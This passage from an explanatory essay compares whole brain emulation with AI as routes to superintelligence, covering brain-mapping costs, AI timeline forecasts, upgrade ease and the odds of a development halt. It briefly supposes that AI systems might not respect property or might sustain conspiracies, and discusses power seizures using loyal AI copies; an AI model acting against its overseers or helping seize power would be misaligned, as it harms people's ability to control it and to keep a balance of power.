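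Bostrom concludes that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the combined risk of both transitions is unclear. Promoting emulation looks better to someone pessimistic about humans solving the control problem, and worse to someone who fears a multipolar outcome or AI modelled on the brain. He also doubts that an emulation transition would necessarily be slow. It might be slow if emulations used hardware inefficiently or differed from people only in speed and number, but emulation could also arrive abruptly, as Grace argued.

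#### What partial success would produce

The essay that calls emulation research net harmful raises a more damaging objection. It accepts that a true emulation could help humanity a great deal, but predicts that AI developers will exploit the partial results long before anyone emulates a whole person.

The essay also predicts that emulation projects will fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. If nobody knows how certain connections change over several hours, engineers could train an artificial network to supply rules that make the whole system perform well. Rules that work are much easier to find than the rules a human brain uses. The result might resemble a person at first but gradually become something else as it learned in an inhuman way. It would then lack much of the human character that made emulation seem safe.

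This objection can outweigh the benefits in the example. Suppose a programme to promote emulation either succeeds, with a total risk of 23.5%, or produces dangerous brain-like AI, with a risk of 40%. Going directly to ordinary AI carries a 30% risk, so the programme reduces danger only if its chance of success is above 61%. These figures are guesses, but few research programmes this difficult start with a chance of success that high.

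The objection applies less to some kinds of research than to others. Mapping the brain's wiring may reveal little about how it learns, and the essay grants that this work could be an exception. Studying the rules by which connections change is more dangerous, because AI developers would most want to copy those rules. But an emulation can't work for long without them, so supporters of emulation can do the safer work first but must eventually do the dangerous work too.

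#### Are emulations more trustworthy?

The 2026 memo questions the strategy's assumption that emulated people would be safer than language models. Its author argues that researchers can see far more of what happens inside language models than inside people, and will have put much more effort into designing and testing the models. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances as unusual as an emulation's, and an imperfect copy might be "effectively drunk or insane". Since drugs and small genetic differences can alter personality, the author expects the effects of making someone much smarter to be very hard to interpret.

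Engineers can have access to a system's internal workings without understanding them, though. They can read every connection in an emulation too, and they can compare its behaviour with decades of knowledge about the original person, whereas an AI system has no original. Emulations therefore have an advantage while they are accurate and unaltered. That advantage shrinks with every upgrade, and superintelligence would probably require many upgrades.

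Another proposal is to use an emulation only as a working example of human values for AI developers to study. According to the memo, this probably wouldn't add much, because developers can already interview people, run experiments with them and train AI on an enormous amount of human writing.

Developing emulations first would be a good strategy if researchers could make them accurate without helping AI developers much, and if the emulated researchers then had a secure lead. Nobody currently knows how to arrange either condition.

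### What has to be ready beforehand

Whichever technology comes first, people can't solve every problem in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with the suggestion that humanity should concentrate on aligning superintelligence and let it solve the rest. They see little sense in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find easily, and limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late.

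Attempts to seize power are different because they can succeed before superintelligence exists. A group that used moderately advanced AI to take over a country would control whatever systems came later, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance of power. The same would be true of a government that filled its army with loyal copies.

Other problems have solutions that are available only for a short time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the last significant treaty on outer space has remained effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, so early rules can last into a period their drafters never imagined. Negotiating new institutions takes years. Political leaders serve fixed terms, so those in office when a fast transition starts will probably still be there when it ends.

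Agreements to share power are also easiest to make before anyone knows who will win. A country with a 20% chance of controlling everything might prefer a guaranteed 20% share. Once it has won, it has no reason to give up the other 80%.

For emulation, the most urgent rules would concern votes, property and copying. MacAskill and Moorhouse share Hanson's concern about giving every copy a vote. Once copies were a majority of voters, changing that rule would require their consent. Detailed safety standards for upgrades could wait, because engineers can't know which tests work until they have an emulation to examine. Legislators could still decide beforehand who could set those standards and stop an upgrade that failed them.

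MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest ways to keep the fastest period manageable. A country with a large lead could slow down and still stay ahead, and governments could require safety tests before release, though such rules would probably need international agreement. Their least obvious suggestion is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. If developers make some of the available software improvements early, fewer remain for the explosion itself, and limits on computing power stop it sooner. An early start reduces the peak speed but leaves less time to write the laws and treaties that must be in place before the explosion begins.

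## Does the question still matter if AI reaches superintelligence first?

Laws about copied voters and upgraded minds will be of no use until someone can emulate a person. Neuroscientists expect that to take decades, while some forecasters think AI could outperform the best human experts by the end of 2027. If both groups are even roughly right, AI will start the takeoff and emulation will come later.

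### Worms, flies and a small piece of mouse

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to behave like the original brain, from an emulation, which has to do so for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a friend asked it about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't.

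Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* for nearly forty years, but they still can't emulate the worm faithfully. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's basic movements. But the model's connections never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain appeared in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu's team used it to build the model that predicted which neurons control feeding and grooming. All the neurons in the model have the same firing threshold and timing, because nobody can measure these for every cell.

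In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model of this kind to a virtual body and showed it walking, cleaning its head and eating. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian analysis of the demonstration, the brain map supplies only the wiring and the number of contacts between neurons. Software predicted which chemical each synapse releases, and the modellers chose the remaining values. The map doesn't show how connections change when a fly learns. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That seems very optimistic, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

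Brain mapping is improving quickly. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, made by Google, the Janelia Research Campus and partners. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that the map has more than 300 million connections and that AI did most of the reconstruction. One program smoothed over the gaps between slices of tissue, and another followed each neuron from slice to slice. In the 1970s, the biologists mapping the worm gave up on computers after about two years and traced its neurons by hand with coloured markers.

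A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a detailed 2025 map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about a five-hundredth of the whole. Models of the mouse brain cover only single regions, such as a model of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex.

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons lists what he thinks any emulation must include: the wiring, some cells other than neurons, hormones and similar influences, realistic neural activity, and changes in the wiring with experience. No existing model has all of these. Learning is especially hard to add because the microscopes that show individual synapses require dead tissue, so researchers can't use them to track how a synapse changes.

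### Scanning a human brain

Scanning a mouse brain with electron microscopes takes about 80 microscope-years, for example 20 machines running for four years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing in ten years would require about 19,000 machines.

The main alternative is expansion microscopy, in which technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original width. Ordinary light microscopes can then pick out synapses, and coloured labels can show which proteins they contain, which electron microscopes mostly can't. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition compares the methods:

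| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy with current optics | 900,000 | not given |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The last row assumes that engineers can combine the best tissue preparation with much faster microscopes, which nobody has yet done at the necessary resolution.

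Progress in AI is already bringing emulation closer by making brains cheaper to map. Schons cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's errors in tracing neurons. He now thinks a complete map is possible in about five years for $100 million, at least 70 times cheaper. Part of the saving comes from a Google program that checks the traces automatically.

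If researchers first successfully emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could be ten times higher, and the dates could be wrong by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise says such a simulation is "likely a few decades away". The memo's author thinks that even Schons's late-2040s date is for a generic human brain with fixed connections. An emulation of a particular person who could keep learning would take longer.

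### What AI forecasters expected in November 2026

Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also forecasts that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on copies of it than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

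Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI was speeding up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

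These forecasts can change quickly. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, the AI Futures Project's model put superintelligence in 2034 as recently as December 2025. The forecast moved by several years in eleven months, largely because of one report, and it could easily move back.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is a good reason to doubt a date as early as 2027, but it hardly changes which technology we should expect first. Even if expert-level AI arrived ten years later than the AI Futures Project expects, it would still come about a decade before Schons's date for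 a human emulation. For emulation to come first, AI would have to stall for about twenty years, or brain research would have to go far better than its researchers expect.

### How soon could AI produce an emulation?

The two sets of forecasts are not independent. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of his field enormously, but not the whole chain of physical experiments. If AI outperformed every expert by 2028, though, the late 2040s would no longer be a sensible estimate for emulation. The 2026 memo estimates how long it would take after that point:

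| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons change with experience | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish take 1–3 months to mature before each round of experiments |
| Emulate a mouse and compare it with real mice | 2–4 months | Each attempt needs a new scan |
| Scan and emulate a human | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives 6 months as a very optimistic minimum and more than a year as more realistic. It assumes that superintelligent AI handles all the design, programming and image analysis, which leaves only laboratory work. If the AI were only at human level, the wait could be longer.

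The equipment is a serious problem for this schedule. By the memo's figures, a one-year human scan would need 16,000 of the faster microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Finishing in four months would take 48,000 microscopes, and finishing in two, 96,000. Factories would have to build them while the experiments on neurons were still running, before anyone was sure which proteins the microscopes had to detect. Waiting for the results would add the manufacturing time to the total.

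The schedule also allows very little time for testing. A few months of experiments on mice can't show whether an emulated person will stay sane for years. An emulation running at five times human speed would take two calendar years to go through ten years of experience.

Other assumptions in the memo may be too pessimistic. Its longer estimates include three or four rounds of neuron experiments in sequence, but a well-funded project could try many more experiments in each round and need fewer rounds. The memo also treats a failed human scan as a disaster because the scan destroys the brain. It would be a disaster for a volunteer who hopes to live on as an emulation, but a project with twenty donated brains could start scanning early and accept some failures.

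Better simulations of molecules might replace many of the neuron experiments. Simulating a measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as making it in a laboratory, but superintelligent programmers might make simulation the cheaper option. The memo's author doubts that they would find a fundamentally better way to scan a brain, but admits not having looked very hard for one. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, expects advanced AI to develop emulation quickly.

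It therefore seems reasonable to guess that an emulation would arrive one to three years after superintelligent AI, provided that somebody wants one enough to pay about $10 billion for it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, AI software could make several years' worth of progress in that time. AI would already be doing the jobs of the emulated engineers in Shulman's 2008 scenario when they arrived, and at the memo's figure of $40,000 an hour, they could not compete on price.

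### Which arguments apply to AI?

Hanson and Shulman were writing about minds that their owners could copy, and each copy of an AI needs far fewer chips than an emulation. By the memo's figures, the 20,000 chips that one emulation needs could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. All the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could therefore run 2,000 emulations or about 2.5 to 5 million copies of the model, so the hardware overhang that may or may not exist for emulations already exists for AI.

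Hanson's argument that copying would push wages down also applies to AI. An AI company can copy its system without the system's consent, so competition can push the price of legal work down to the cost of computing as soon as the AI is good enough to do it.

AI models are easier to steal than emulations would be. A thief who needed a month to copy an emulation over a ten-gigabit connection could copy a trillion-parameter AI model, stored at two bytes per parameter, in less than half an hour. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself.

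Physical experiments hold back AI as much as they would emulations. Dario Amodei made the same point in a 2024 essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*: "Intelligence may be very powerful ...". Social friction holds AI back too. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) argues that even if AI stopped improving, institutions and labour markets would take more than a decade to absorb what companies have already deployed. The article gives no calculation for this figure, but the figure fits the slow adoption that economists have measured so far.

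#### Upgrading is much easier

The biggest difference between emulated minds and AI systems is how easily they can be upgraded. Small changes to a copied brain may only make it worse, whereas AI companies routinely redesign and retrain their systems. They can also abandon a design that has stopped improving and try another.

Recent data show how fast AI can improve. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it learns to follow instructions or solve problems. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithmic measure OpenAI used fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, and the faster period covers less than a year, so the new trend may not last.

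In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress, rather than larger training runs, has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes many experiments. His account supports the view that AI has low recalcitrance, but it does not prove that software could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips.

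AI developers also have a feedback loop that emulation researchers lack. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. An AI that helps design its successor can make it more capable as well as cheaper, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires those gains in capability.

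#### Less sudden, but also less human

Grace's argument that copying a finished design could succeed abruptly does not apply to AI, because people have been building AI step by step and selling each version. The public has therefore had years of warning that AI was coming, but much less warning of changes in pace. For example, OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in about February 2026, and the company published the figures nine months later.

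Many of the reassuring arguments about emulations also fail for AI. Hanson expected emulations to respect property, and their conspiracies to break up, because people behave that way. An AI system may have learned a lot about people without sharing the motives that make these predictions plausible. Some dangers also disappear. For example, an AI model doesn't have to grow old after a century of experience, because its owner can start every task with a fresh copy that has lost nothing it needs.

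The argument that emulation would lead to a slow takeoff is therefore weaker when applied to AI. Physical production and institutions would delay the effects on the wider economy in much the same way, but the difficulty of improving a copied brain would no longer slow research.

### When emulations would still matter

Emulations could still affect the transition if governments stopped AI development for long enough. Trusted people could then be copied to work on AI safety, or could upgrade themselves cautiously, without more capable AI overtaking them.

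How long the halt must last depends on when it begins. A year might be enough if AI can already do most of the emulation research, but researchers may need about twenty years if governments stop AI well before that point. If a halt is equally likely to collapse in any month, its chance of lasting for time T is exp(−T/L), where L is the average length of such a halt.

| Average length of a halt | Chance of lasting 1 year | Chance of lasting 20 years |
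|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | Almost none |
| 5 years | 82% | 2% |
| 20 years | 95% | 37% |

The strategy therefore works best if governments stop AI development at a late stage, when AI is most useful for brain research and also most dangerous. They would have to let existing systems design experiments and trace neurons while preventing anyone from using them to build better AI.

Current proposals are much milder. Anthropic has postponed its next training run for at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their systems well enough.

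A country acting alone would struggle to halt AI development for a year. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models. It concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep some of its lead. But a year-long halt would use up nearly all of even the larger lead, so a halt long enough to develop emulation would almost certainly need China's agreement.

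Better algorithms make such an agreement harder to enforce. Many proposals rely on inspectors watching the largest computing clusters. A forum user argues in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's low training figures undermine this approach, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous systems. A reply points out that the figures cover most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the most powerful may have needed more. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家), Anthropic now recommends regulating developers from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. If algorithms became three times more efficient every year, that tenfold reduction would offset only about two years of progress. A twenty-year halt would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms as well as large training runs.

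The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that world politics would then permit a halt, for a combined chance of 1%. Spending $100 million on emulation now would bring it forward by only about nine days, because later AI would do most of the work anyway. The memo therefore advises against funding emulation research to make the AI transition safer. The percentages are guesses, and someone who thought a long halt was likely would reach a different conclusion.

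A halt to ordinary AI research could also make brain research riskier. The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would speed up today's AI by only about a day. After a halt, though, the quickest way to restart the race might be the brain-inspired AI that Shulman and others expect from partial results.

Without a halt, emulation could still matter to people who want to live on as software or keep up with AI. Shulman doubts that improvements to biological brains would let people keep up with advanced AI for more than a few weeks or months. An emulation would be easier to alter than a biological brain. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that modifying a brain might take superhuman intelligence, which would make upgraded emulations an unpromising route to superintelligence. If AI reaches superintelligence first, emulated people might be able to use it to become superintelligent themselves.
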